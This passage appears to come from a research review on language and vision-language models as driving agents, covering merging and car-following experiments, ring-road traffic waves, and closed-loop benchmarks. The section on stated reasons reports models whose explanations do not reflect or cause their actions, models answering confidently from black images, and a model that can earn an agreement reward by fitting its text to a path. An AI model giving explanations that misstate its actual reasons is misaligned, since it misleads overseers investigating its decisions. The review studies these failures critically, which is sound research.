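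*Are base Large Language Models good human driver models?* (Mooi, 2026), the master's thesis behind the study, attributes o3's behaviour to its input, because people judge movement by eye while the model received exact distances and calculated with them. Mohammad and colleagues also suspect the text format, though they don't rule out biases in the training data. The format cannot be the whole explanation, because o3 responded to relative speed as people do after the researchers removed certain parts of the prompt.

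### Similar gaps, different collision rates

The researchers also compared how the merges turned out.

| Measure | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions (%) | 2.83 | 0.00 | 25.45 |
| Mean gap at the merge (m) | 3.85 | 9.28 | 3.84 |
| Mean deviation from initial speed (m/s) | 0.66 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| Both drivers clearly changed speed (%) | 53.0 | 94.5 | 42.7 |

Gemini looks much more human than o3 on the last three measures, but it crashed in 28 of its 110 runs, about nine times the human rate. It would have seemed an excellent model of a human driver if judged only by the average gap.

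The average gaps also match less closely when collisions are included. The averages leave out runs that ended in a collision, and counting each of those as a gap of zero would lower the average to about 2.9 m for Gemini, but only to 3.7 m for people. Gemini's gaps also varied more with the starting position, and were smallest when it was least clear which car should go first. A second regression in the study implies that with equal speeds and no projected headway for either car, Gemini left about 2.7 m and people 3.5 m. When one car had a 4 m advantage, Gemini left slightly more than people did.

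o3 was safe in a way that people were not. In nearly every run both cars changed speed, while in about half of the human trials one driver did most of the adjusting. One possible reason is that the prompt told the model to keep an appropriate distance and avoid risks, an instruction the human drivers did not have. But when Mohammad and colleagues removed that line, o3's average gap was still 9.42 m.

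The human benchmark is imperfect because nobody gets hurt in a simulator. Mooi cites research in which drivers on real roads left gaps of about 10 m at similar speeds. If that figure is right, o3's gaps may be closer to everyday driving than the participants' were. The human collision rate in the simulator is also far too high for a real road, so it can't serve as a safety standard.

Both models did reproduce one finer detail of human control. People hold roughly the same acceleration for a while and then switch to another, rather than adjusting the pedals continuously, so a graph of their speed consists of straight segments. The set-up may have encouraged the models to do the same, because each saw its previous plan when making a new one. Without the previous plan, Gemini lost the pattern, but o3 kept it.

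Mohammad and colleagues combined these observations into a score. Both models reproduced four of five human patterns, failing only on relative speed. Two of the five patterns, that the gap grows with projected headway and that it does not depend on relative speed, hold only under some choices of statistics. Mooi analysed data from the same human experiment with a regression that allows for differences between drivers, and found that the gap depended on relative speed but not significantly on headway. The score of four out of five is therefore less reliable than the collision rates.

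### Changing the prompt

To see which instructions mattered, Mohammad and colleagues removed one part of the prompt at a time. The table shows the collision rate and the number of human patterns out of five.

| Part removed | o3: collisions (%) | o3: patterns | Gemini: collisions (%) | Gemini: patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 4 | 25.45 | 4 |
| Recent movement of both cars | 2.73 | 4 | 38.18 | 3 |
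| Previous plan | 2.73 | 5 | 16.36 | 2 |
| Instruction to avoid collisions | 3.64 | 4 | 30.91 | 4 |
| Instruction to be human-like | 1.82 | 4 | 14.55 | 4 |
| Instruction to keep a distance | 0.91 | 4 | 26.36 | 4 |
| Instruction to reassess | 0.91 | 3 | 27.27 | 4 |
| Choice to merge or yield | 0.91 | 5 | 38.18 | 3 |

Gemini had the fewest collisions when the prompt left out the instruction to behave in a human-like way. The study reports 55 runs per shortened prompt, so the 14.55% collision rate means 8 collisions, compared with about 14 expected in 55 runs at the full prompt's rate. Chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in ten. If the effect is real, the instruction made Gemini collide more often without making its driving more human-like, since it reproduced the same four patterns either way.

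No change helped both models. Without its previous plan, o3 began to respond to relative speed as people do and so matched all five patterns. Gemini had fewer collisions without its previous plan but matched only two of the patterns. Removing the explicit choice between merging and yielding also led o3 to match all five, but Gemini then crashed in 38.18% of its runs.

Mooi encountered even larger differences while developing the prompt with a cheaper model, GPT-4.1, which crashed in 39.1% to 99.1% of runs depending on the prompt version. The worst version added a target speed to a minimal prompt, and the cars kept almost exactly to that speed and hit each other. GPT-4.1 had its lowest collision rate when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Removing that request from the final prompt barely changed o3's collision rate and made its driving match more of the human patterns. An instruction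 that improves one model may therefore make another less human-like, so researchers have to test each combination of model and prompt.

The experiment also simplified merging. The cars moved in one dimension, the models knew every position exactly, and the simulation waited for their answers. The models ran at only one temperature, the setting that controls how much their answers vary. The same model drove both cars in each run, so the results don't show how o3 or Gemini would merge with a person. Nine pairs of mostly young adults are a small sample of human drivers, however many trials they completed. Both models date from 2025, and their several successors may behave differently.

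### Other models and other languages

Bao, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior*, gave GPT, DeepSeek and Llama written descriptions of a wider range of everyday situations: merging onto a motorway, letting another car merge, following a cyclist and approaching a pedestrian crossing. The models had to choose an aggressive action that puts the car's own progress first, a neutral one that involves some negotiation, or a conservative one that gives way early.

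The descriptions varied in details such as the weather, speeds, vehicle type and whether the passenger was in a hurry. Bao and colleagues used a version of logistic regression for ordered choices to estimate the effect of each detail. All three models became more cautious when cyclists or pedestrians were involved, as human drivers should. They also responded to the passenger's urgency. GPT was the most conservative, while DeepSeek and Llama were more assertive, especially towards other vehicles.

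The models also chose more assertive actions when prompted in Chinese than in English, and the most assertive ones in French. To check that the translations weren't responsible, the researchers translated the prompts back and compared their tone. A human might drive differently in Paris than in London because of the traffic, but not because a passenger speaks French. Yang and colleagues had shown that designers can use real drivers' accounts to change an agent's driving style, and this experiment shows that the style can also change without anyone intending it.

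One preliminary result looks particularly unlike human behaviour. When the description mentioned an emergency vehicle, adding that its lights and sirens were on made no material difference to the models' choices, although people are supposed to treat an ambulance very differently when its siren is on. The models may already have been giving way to any emergency vehicle, which would explain the result.

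These were single decisions in text, with no moving traffic and no human answers for comparison, so they can show that the models' driving styles differ, but not which model drives most like a person.

### Following another car

Car-following is a simpler test, because the driver only chooses a speed and has nothing to negotiate. *GenFollower* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 100 recorded human drivers from Waymo's public data, each following another car for 15 seconds. GPT-4 received the last four seconds of both cars' speeds and the gap between them, and predicted the following car's speed half a second later. The researchers calculated the new gap from that speed and compared it with the human driver's. They did the same with conventional models fitted to human driving.

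| Model | Mean squared error of the gap (m²) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 14.21 | 30 |
| Neural network with memory (LSTM) | 15.68 | 2 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 20.14 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 22.44 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 25.69 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.85 | 0 |
| IDM | 37.25 | 0 |

The square root of the error, which gives its rough size in metres, was about 4.5 m for GPT-4, 6.1 m for the IDM and 3.8 m for the simple neural network. GPT-4's result is good for a model without any training on the task. The neural network came closest to human gaps but crashed in 30% of cases, so, as in the merging study, closely matching average human behaviour did not make a driver safe.

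GPT-4 had no collisions in 100 cases, which is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 4%. This result was also partly due to two safety rules in the prompt. The car had to drive more slowly than the one ahead when the gap was below 2.5 m, and stop when it was below 1 m. The smaller GPT-3.5 crashed in 8% of cases despite these rules. Training it on 50 examples of human driving slightly reduced both its error and its collisions.

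Chen and colleagues published one of GPT-4's answers in full, and it contains a mistake about relative speed. The car ahead was driving at about 8 m/s and the following car at 7.6 m/s, so the gap was growing, but GPT-4 described it as slowly closing. It still chose a sensible speed, 7.8 m/s. One example doesn't show how often GPT-4 makes this mistake, but the models in the merging study also had trouble with relative speed.

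Some of the 4.5 m may be ordinary variation between drivers, since each case has only one recorded driver. Chen and colleagues question whether a self-driving car should copy the way people follow other cars, since some of the recorded drivers are aggressive and others overcautious.

Later research uses language models as a source of knowledge instead of as the driver. *A knowledge-informed deep learning paradigm for generalizable and stability-optimized car-following models* addresses the problem that models fitted to one set of human recordings often do badly elsewhere. The researchers extracted general car-following knowledge from language models and used it to train a small neural network. They also designed the network to keep traffic stable, which following one car well does not ensure.

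### A ring road full of language-model drivers

Small differences between drivers can cause a traffic jam. In a 2008 experiment, Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 people to drive around a 230 m circular track at about 30 km/h. Stop-and-go waves formed even though nothing blocked the road. *Sustained Heterogeneity* repeats the experiment in simulation with 22 copies of GLM-4-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Every half second, each copy received its car's speed, the gap ahead, the speed of the car in front and the last five seconds of movement. It then raised, lowered or kept its target speed.

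The simulated drivers also produced stop-and-go waves. Their average speed was 5.44 m/s, below the target of 8.33 m/s. When the IDM controlled all the cars, they moved steadily at 7.81 m/s. Adding random noise to the IDM cars' acceleration or giving each car different settings did not produce comparable waves.

The waves seem to start with inconsistent decisions. In one example, three cars had gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 m and were closing slowly on the cars ahead. Two of the copies reduced their target speed by 0.1 m/s, but the third, which had the smallest gap, raised it by 0.5 m/s. In 17.8% of the decision rounds in one run, at least two cars in similar situations made opposite changes. These changes gradually used up the space between cars until one had to brake hard, and the braking then spread backwards. None of the 22 cars consistently leaned towards speeding up or slowing down across five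 runs, so the copies didn't have lasting driving styles of their own.

The researchers compared the waves with those of human drivers, taking some of the human figures from later ring-road studies.

| Measure | People | GLM-4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Backward speed of the wave (km/h) | about 20 | 18.7–19.0 |
| Time for a wave to go round (s) | 45–55 | 43.6–44.2 |
| Variation in speed (m/s) | 1–3 | 1.96–2.03 |
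| Density at which jams form (cars per km) | 80–90 | 50–60 |

The values in the first three rows are close, but they are weak evidence that the model makes human-like decisions. As the researchers point out, wave speed is a property of the traffic, not of the language model. The last row is more informative about the drivers themselves. The model did worse than people there, with jams forming in much lighter traffic.

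A few language-model drivers among IDM cars were enough to cause a jam in dense traffic. With 22 cars on the track, the tipping point was about five language-model drivers, when 6 of 11 runs ended in a jam. With 18 cars it was nine, and with ten cars no jam formed even when the language model drove all of them. These thresholds depend on the length of the track. When about 27% of the drivers were language models, all ten runs on the short ring jammed fully, but none of three did on a ring twice as long with the same density. The thresholds may also depend on the model and its instructions, since the study used only one model and one prompt, in Chinese. The prompt told the drivers to keep creeping forward instead of stopping, and not to brake hard every time the car ahead did.

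The collision-preventing layer, which includes the IDM, had a large influence on the result. In the slowest and tightest parts of a jam, its hand-written rules determine much of how the cars move. Below 2.2 m/s, fixed rules replace the model's choice and determine how the car moves off. If the gap is under 2.5 m and shrinking, the IDM can brake harder than the model chose. Emergency braking becomes possible when the time to collision falls below two seconds. In normal driving, the layer limits how hard and how suddenly a car can accelerate or brake.

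The researchers tested weaker versions of the layer in one run each. There were no collisions with the full layer, 84 with a softer version and 7,848 with a minimal one. The last number probably counts the same contact many times, since only 22 cars drove for five minutes. Still, it shows that the layer prevented the collisions and that GLM-4-Flash did not keep a safe distance by itself, although its prompt told it never to hit the car in front. The variation in speed was 2.11 m/s with the full layer, 1.98 with the softer one and 3.00 with the minimal one, so the layer doesn't seem to cause the waves.

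## Do the agents' stated reasons explain their decisions?

In the car-following test, GPT-4 mistook a growing gap for a closing one but still chose to drive slightly faster. Its explanation is very unlikely to have been the real reason, since drivers don't normally speed up when a gap is closing. Designers who describe their agents as thinking like people often cite such explanations, so it matters whether the explanations give the agents' actual reasons.

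An explanation can describe the scene correctly, match the car's behaviour, or cause that behaviour. These three properties need separate tests. To check the description, researchers degrade or remove the image and see whether the answers get worse. To check agreement, they compare the manoeuvre in the text with the planned path. To check causation, they alter the reasoning or its inputs and see whether the path changes. A model can pass the first two tests and fail the third, just as a driver may brake by reflex and then give a good reason for it.

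### Answers without a picture

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built the DriveBench benchmark from 19,200 images and 20,498 questions. The questions cover how other road users are moving, what they will do next, what the agent's car should do and how it is about to move. Twelve vision-language models answered them with clear images, with images corrupted in 15 ways (such as by fog, a dirty lens or a failed camera) and with completely black images. GPT-3.5 graded the answers out of 100.

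The grades hardly depended on the images. GPT-4o's advice on what the car should do scored 75.75 with clear images, 75.36 with corrupted ones and 73.21 with black ones. A grader may reward fluent writing, so the multiple-choice questions are a stricter test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Movement of others: clear → black image | Agent's own car: clear → black image |
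|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 → 59.5 | 25.5 → 24.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 → 58.5 | 36.5 → 40.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 → 34.5 | 33.5 → 24.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0 → 23.5 | 23.0 → 36.5 |
| People | 93.3 (clear only) | 69.5 (clear only) |
| Random guessing | about 33 | 25 |

GPT-4o did no better with the image than without it. It could guess answers because the question names the camera and the object's position in the image, and because most vehicles are going ahead. Without the image, though, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL-72B fell to about chance or below on questions about how other road users were moving, so they had been using it for those questions. Poor grounding is common in these models but not universal, and all of them now have newer versions.

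A model shown a black image should report that it can't see, so a confident answer is a failure in itself. Most models reported this only after a hint. When the question mentioned the corruption, GPT-4o's accuracy on dark images fell by 13 points. The drop partly reflects better behaviour, because Xie and colleagues found that models more often declined to judge from the image.

Newer models trained for driving did better on a different test. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) took objects that a model had named as its reason for acting, erased them from the camera images and ran the model again. In 425 such tests across three vision-language-action models, the new explanations never treated the erased object as still present.

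Mentioning the right objects is easier than knowing which of them matter. At a green light, the light is the reason the car proceeds, a pedestrian at the kerb would matter only if they stepped out, and a parked van may not matter at all. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on such distinctions. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four scored below guessing, though the test counted unreadable answers as wrong.

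### Knowing the rules

An explanation can also sound right because it cites the correct traffic rule. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025) used a benchmark called DriveQA to measure how well models know the rules. It has 448,000 questions about images of signs and junctions, and 26,000 text questions based on the official driver's handbooks of all 50 US states and Washington, DC.

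GPT-4o answered 92% of the text questions correctly when it reasoned in steps and had relevant handbook passages in its prompt. It scored lowest, at 77%, on questions about numbers, such as speed and distance limits. It scored 97% on questions about right of way and lane choice at junctions. These scores may overstate its ability because GPT-4o also wrote the questions, although people checked them.

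With images, GPT-4o recognized about 94% of the signs but judged right of way correctly in only 51 to 60% of cases, depending on the junction and the camera angle. So it could state the rule for a junction described in words much more reliably than it could apply the rule to one shown in an image. Its sign recognition accuracy also fell to 79% when all the wrong options came from the same category as the right one.

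Training on DriveQA raised the score of a small model, Mini-InternVL, on the junction images from about 26% to between 74 and 87%. Learning the rules improved driving only a little. In an open-loop test on nuScenes, the same kind of training reduced one model's average path error from 3.06 to 2.71 m and another's from 2.98 to 2.91 m. Both errors are still more than three times Agent-Driver's.

### Does the car do what the text announces?

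*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, presents a VLA model that writes a short explanation and then plans a path. After ordinary training on examples, the explanation and the path sometimes disagreed. At one stop sign, the explanation described the car stopping and then accelerating, but in the planned path the car stopped halfway and did not start again.

NVIDIA addressed this with reinforcement learning. A program translates each planned path into simple movements such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", extracts the intended behaviour from the model's explanation and compares the two. The model earns 1 point if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise, including when the program can't interpret the explanation. A larger reasoning model provides a separate reward by grading the explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference. The table shows the results for a small version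 of the model.

| Training | Explanation grade | Agreement with path | Path error (m) | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 6.9 |
| + reward for explanation | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 | 5.8 |
| + reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 | 6.2 |
| + reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 | 3.7 |

In the second row, rewarding good explanations made them much better but made the car less likely to follow them, so judging an agent by its explanations can be misleading. Rewarding agreement between the explanation and the car's path corrected this and also brought the paths closer to the human driver's. However, the model can earn this reward by adjusting its text to fit a path it would have taken anyway, so a high score doesn't show that the reasoning determines the path.

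Manalu and colleagues compared models' text with the paths they produced, using scenes in which the text committed to going left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset and 66 of 74 from another. Two Alpamayo models did no better than chance. The path matched the text in 59 of 121 scenes for a version of Alpamayo-R1 without reinforcement learning, and in 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5, which has the same architecture but was also trained with reinforcement learning.

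The comparison probably underrates Alpamayo and overrates AutoVLA. Alpamayo's text often mentions a "nudge" around an obstacle, which may move the car less than a metre, and a slight bend in the road can shift the end of the path further than that. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, such as "turn left", as part of its input, so its text and path may both follow the instruction without either depending on the other.

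### Does the reasoning cause the action?

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different information and compared how well they planned. They used about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, with reasoning that GPT-4.1 wrote to explain the human driver's path. "Car data" in the table means the car's current speed, recent movement and navigation goal. The scores are out of 100, for three-second plans.

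| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, car data, reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15 |
| Images, car data | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55 |
| Car data only | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45 |
| Images, reasoning | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58 |

Reasoning and images made almost no difference to how well the models planned. A model given no images planned as well as one given them, by continuing the car's current motion towards its goal. Agent-Driver's planner had also done well when given only the car's own state.

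Song and colleagues then replaced the decision in the reasoning text with an incompatible one from another scene and let the model go on to plan. The scores stayed at 92.39 and 92.17. In another test, they mirrored the car's recent movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the planned manoeuvre also reversed, while the text still argued correctly for the original direction.

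The researchers conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training, which seems right for their models. But a blind model can pass the test with 92 points, so the test rarely requires seeing the road or reasoning about it, and the result is little evidence about difficult scenes. The individual paths could also have changed while the average score stayed the same.

Manalu and colleagues measured the paths themselves. They edited the explanation a model had just written, left everything else alone and let the model plan again. Because any change of wording can disturb a model, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

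effect = distance(edited, original) − distance(paraphrased, original)

Each distance is the average gap in metres between two planned paths. For scale, the last column shows how far blanking the cameras moved the path.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision swapped with another scene's | Decision rewritten to a different one | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
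| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

For ORION and AutoVLA, having some text mattered more than what the text meant. ORION's design helps explain this, because its planner works from an internal summary instead of the written words. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, describes a related arrangement, chosen for speed, in which the text and path come from the same visual features but the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

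In Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, changing the decision stated in the text moved the planned path by about half a metre or more, up to a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. Its reasoning can therefore influence what it does. But deleting the text moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did, which suggests that the model would usually have planned much the same path without writing anything.

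A stronger effect wouldn't necessarily be better. If one sentence wrongly calls for nudging left into a plainly visible truck, a safe driver should ignore it. A model that always followed its text would be easy to explain, but it would also carry out every mistake in the text. For the reasoning to explain the decision, the path must follow the reasoning when it fits the scene, and edits that contradict the scene can't fully test that.

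### Making the model reconsider

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual VLA*, tried to make the model's reasoning affect its driving. Their model first writes a plan as a timed series of meta-actions covering 6.4 seconds. It can then reason about what would happen if it followed this plan and revise the meta-actions before producing the path. In one example, it detected a pedestrian crossing and changed its plan to slow down and wait.

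To teach this, the researchers ran an earlier version of the driving model on recorded drives and looked for scenes where it planned a poor path but planned a better one when given the human driver's meta-actions. A larger model then wrote a short criticism of each faulty plan, and the driving model learned from these criticisms.

The path depends on the meta-actions. Giving the earlier version the human driver's meta-actions cut its error from 0.84 to 0.48 m, measured on the best of six proposed paths. The benefit of the criticism is less clear.

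| Version | Error, best of six paths (m) | Average error (m) | Share of scenes with criticism (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 0.841 | 1.622 | 0 |
| Model decides when to criticize | 0.765 | 1.561 | 15 |
| Criticism switched off | 0.790 | 1.489 | 0 |
| Criticism forced every time | 0.932 | 2.114 | 100 |

Most of the gain that Peng and colleagues report seems to come from training on difficult scenes, with a smaller and mixed contribution from reconsidering on the road. When they switched the criticism off, about two thirds of the improvement in the best path remained, and the average path was better than with it on. They stress that the model did best when it chose for itself when to reconsider, and that its collision rate fell from 2.24% to 1.91%. Forcing the model to reconsider every plan made it worse than before the training, because it changed plans that had been right.

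*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Gammelli and Pavone, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model decides. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. The paper's training method raised faithfulness by 4% over the best existing alignment method and by 18% over training on path error alone, while driving performance stayed competitive.

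### What the explanations are good for

An explanation that didn't cause the action can still help developers find mistakes. If the text leaves out a cyclist or places a parked car in the wrong lane, developers have reason to check what the model perceived, and the erased-object test suggests that the text of recent models does reflect the image. After a crash, the text is much weaker evidence of why the car acted as it did. "I slowed down for the pedestrian" may accurately describe the scene and the car's movement without giving the actual reason the car slowed down. An agent may also describe a mistake accurately and still not correct it, as the real-car tests in DrivingBench found.

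Explanations can also help detect errors. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studies how to compare a model's text with its planned path while the car is driving. A mismatch is suspicious whether or not the text caused the path. The comparison is hard because the text refers to things in the scene ("yield to the car from the right"), while the path is a list of coordinates. It can also miss errors, because if the model has overlooked a pedestrian, its text and path may agree perfectly.

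## How do language-based drivers perform in closed-loop simulation?

Many results for camera-based models come from open-loop tests. Closed-loop tests aren't necessarily demanding. In one, Song and colleagues' model scored as well without images as with them. Newer closed-loop tests use photorealistic copies of real streets, or obstacles that were absent from the models' training data. Several compare drivers with and without a language model on the same routes.

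### How small errors grow

In a closed-loop test, a 2° heading error moves the car about 35 cm sideways for every 10 m it travels, so the next camera image shows the road from a slightly unusual angle. A model that learned by copying people has seen few such images, so its next plan is likely to be a little worse.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on 269 turns from three photorealistic simulators: AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM. One planner, garage, has no language model. Inside junctions, its planned position two seconds ahead fell outside a 1 m corridor around the human path in 2 to 3% of frames when it planned from the human driver's recorded positions, and in 12% when it planned from positions it had driven to itself.

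Rotating the car by 4° at the entrance to a junction, in the more harmful direction, made garage fail 3 of 17 turns that it otherwise passed. WA-JEPA, a planner built around a world model, failed 14 of 44. Moving the car 5 cm sideways almost never mattered. In a second experiment, turning each of garage's plans to correct the car's heading error, typically 0.7°, rescued 7 of 10 failed turns, while turning the plans by the same angle in a random direction rescued none. The samples are small, but both experiments suggest that slight heading errors determine whether many turns succeed. On a straight road, most of the models steer back to their line, so a test with few turns can miss the problem.

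### What open-loop scores leave out

Researchers have known about the weakness of open-loop scores since the first driving agents appeared. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that a planner could match the best results on nuScenes using only the car's own motion. Much of nuScenes is simple driving in which the car continues roughly as before, so a planner that extends the current motion is usually close to the human path, even though it would drive into a stopped car.

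NAVSIM doesn't score plans by their distance from the human path, but its first version takes only one plan per scene and gives the model no feedback. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, therefore classes it as open-loop evaluation with better metrics. The second version adds a second plan, but this is based on images rendered in advance near the place the human driver reached four seconds later, so the model never sees a view that its own plan produced.

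Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, looked for the reasons why high open-loop scores fail to carry over. They built a platform that runs the same planners in closed loop on several kinds of map and traffic. One cause is that the simulated images look different from the training images. The researchers could largely undo this by adjusting how the model encodes what it sees. The larger cause lies in the training objective. In closed loop, a planner predicts H steps, carries out the first k of them and plans again, and what counts is the total

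J = Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ)

over the whole drive. Here r is the reward for action a in situation s at step t, and γ gives later steps less weight. Open-loop training in effect sets k equal to H. It grades each plan as if the car would follow it to the end while other traffic ignored the car. Zhao and colleagues found that the correlation between open-loop and closed-loop scores fell sharply once the drive lasted longer than a single plan. Without retraining the planners, they changed how these rank their candidate paths and how often they plan again, along with the adjustment for images. This raised closed-loop performance by up to 22%.

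*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight methods on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. Distance from the human path did not predict the Bench2Drive driving score, but NAVSIM's safety-based score did, with a correlation of 0.90. Of the NAVSIM score's components, progress was the best predictor (0.83). The collision component was a weak predictor (0.45) because nearly every method scored close to the maximum on it.

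The correlation is based on only eight methods, so the data are also consistent with a true value of about 0.5. A high correlation across weak and strong planners is also weak evidence of a correlation among the strong ones alone. In the turning tests, Gao and colleagues had NAVSIM scores for four released models, all between 88.6 and 91.7 out of 100. The models' plans succeeded on 86 to 95% of NAVSIM's own turns. In closed loop, the same four models passed between 9 and 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient.

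Closed-loop tests also vary in how far a car can get without reacting to what is in front of it, and a score is most informative when the car cannot get far. *Driving on Memory* (2026) tested a planner without a camera on HUGSIM's nuScenes scenes, in drives of up to 56 seconds. The planner scored 32.2%, not far below the 36.4% scored by DrivoR, a camera-based planner without language. On another simulator, the gap between DrivoR and the planners without cameras was much larger in closed loop than in open loop.

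### Familiar routes and altered ones

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, designed such a test in CARLA. It has 100 pairs of short routes, 219 m long on average. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting point and traffic. One contains a standard CARLA situation of the kind that models train on, and the other changes one thing about it. There are four kinds of change:

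- Something irrelevant appears, such as a construction site in a lane the car isn't using.
- An unfamiliar obstacle blocks the lane, and the car must steer around it.
- An unfamiliar object requires braking, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian.
- The situation requires unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road.

A rule-based program with access to the simulator's own data completed 95.3% of the altered routes, so nearly all of them are solvable. The drop for each model, as *BLUE* (2026), a paper on language use in driving models, sets out, is

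change = 100 × (altered − familiar) / familiar

The table compares two drivers that contain a language model, ORION and SimLingo, with four that do not. The figures for BevAD and TFv6 come from *AutoAgent0*, which uses the same benchmark.

| Driver | Language model | Sensors | Driving score: familiar → altered | Success rate (%): familiar → altered | Average of both: score, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
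| ORION | yes | cameras | 53.0 → 51.2 | 52.0 → 46.0 | 52.1, 49.0% |
| SimLingo | yes | one camera | 82.6 → 71.7 | 79.3 → 55.0 | 77.2, 67.2% |
| HiP-AD | no | cameras | 74.1 → 67.1 | 70.7 → 56.7 | 70.6, 63.7% |
| TF++ | no | camera, lidar | 83.3 → 75.4 | 78.5 → 61.1 | 79.4, 69.8% |
| BevAD | no | cameras | 87.4 → 82.3 | 83.3 → 68.7 | 84.9, 76.0% |
| TFv6 | no | camera, lidar | 90.2 → 79.5 | 93.3 → 70.7 | 84.9, 82.0% |

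TFv6 did best overall. On the altered routes, it succeeded 15.7 percentage points more often than SimLingo. With 100 routes, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. SimLingo also trailed TF++ by 6 points on the same routes, but that gap could be due to chance.

Every driver did worse on the altered routes. The seven trained drivers in the original study lost 22.8% of their success rate on average. SimLingo lost 30.6% and TFv6 24.2%. ORION lost only 11.5%, but this is weak evidence of robustness because it already failed about half of the familiar routes. ORION scored 77.8 on Bench2Drive but 53.0 on Fail2Drive's familiar routes, which use the same simulator. This suggests that it depends heavily on the particular roads and situations of a benchmark.

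When a wall blocked the road, usually with a life-sized photograph of a road printed on it, all four of the strongest drivers in the study (HiP-AD, TF++, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0) fell from nearly perfect scores to zero. TF++ didn't stop even though it has lidar, which measures the distance to the wall whatever is printed on it. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, yet it did worst of the four when trucks or hay bales blocked the road. These drivers had apparently learned which manoeuvres go with which objects in CARLA, without learning a general concept of blocked and free space.

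SimLingo also had this problem, despite its language model. When a small group of pedestrians walked along its lane, it collided with them in 87% of cases. Its text often described a nonexistent car or cyclist ahead, probably because it had followed cars and cyclists in training. It also stopped too early or too late at stop signs with snow or stickers on them, and its stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33%.

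### A small policy and a large one

NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are the best-known open VLA models for driving, and NVIDIA trains them on far more data than academic groups have. In November 2026, KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* reported that a policy with 68 million parameters and no language model scored higher than both Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 in closed-loop driving in AlpaSim. Those Alpamayo models have about 10 billion parameters, roughly 150 times as many.

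The small policy took less than a day to train on eight graphics processors, using about 1,800 hours of public recordings, whereas NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of its own recordings. The small policy receives the current front-camera image, the image from one second earlier, and the car's speed. It can also receive points 40, 60 and 80 m ahead on the intended route.

KE:SAI attributes the result largely to preventing shortcuts. Since cars mostly keep their speed, a model can do well in training by copying the current speed, but it will then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. It can also steer from one route point to the next without looking at the road. The researchers therefore trained the policy in three stages, first to recognize the road and other vehicles, then to plan with its speed as an added input, and finally to use route points. Even in the last stage, 75%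 of the training examples contained no route points.

In NVIDIA's tests on 913 AlpaSim scenes, Alpamayo 2 Super did not clearly drive better than Alpamayo 1.5, although it has 34 billion parameters and is more than three times as large. It scored 1.50 ± 0.13, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5, so the margins overlap. Its open-loop error was also almost the same, at 0.911 m compared with 0.916 m. NVIDIA's score can exceed 1, so it is not comparable with AlpaSim scores that other researchers report on a scale from 0 to 1.

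The turning tests of Gao and colleagues give a broader comparison, because they cover three simulators. The table shows the percentage of turns passed.

| Driver | Language model | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | yes | 66.0 | 28.2 | 41.9 |
| AutoVLA | yes | 18.6 | 12.9 | 41.9 |
| garage | no | 54.2 | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| DrivoR | no | 13.2 | 37.8 | 54.3 |
| WA-JEPA | no | 8.9 | 33.3 | 68.1 |
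| UniAD | no | 4.3 | 9.2 | 57.1 |
| Recorded human drive | – | 100 | 89.4 | 88.0 |

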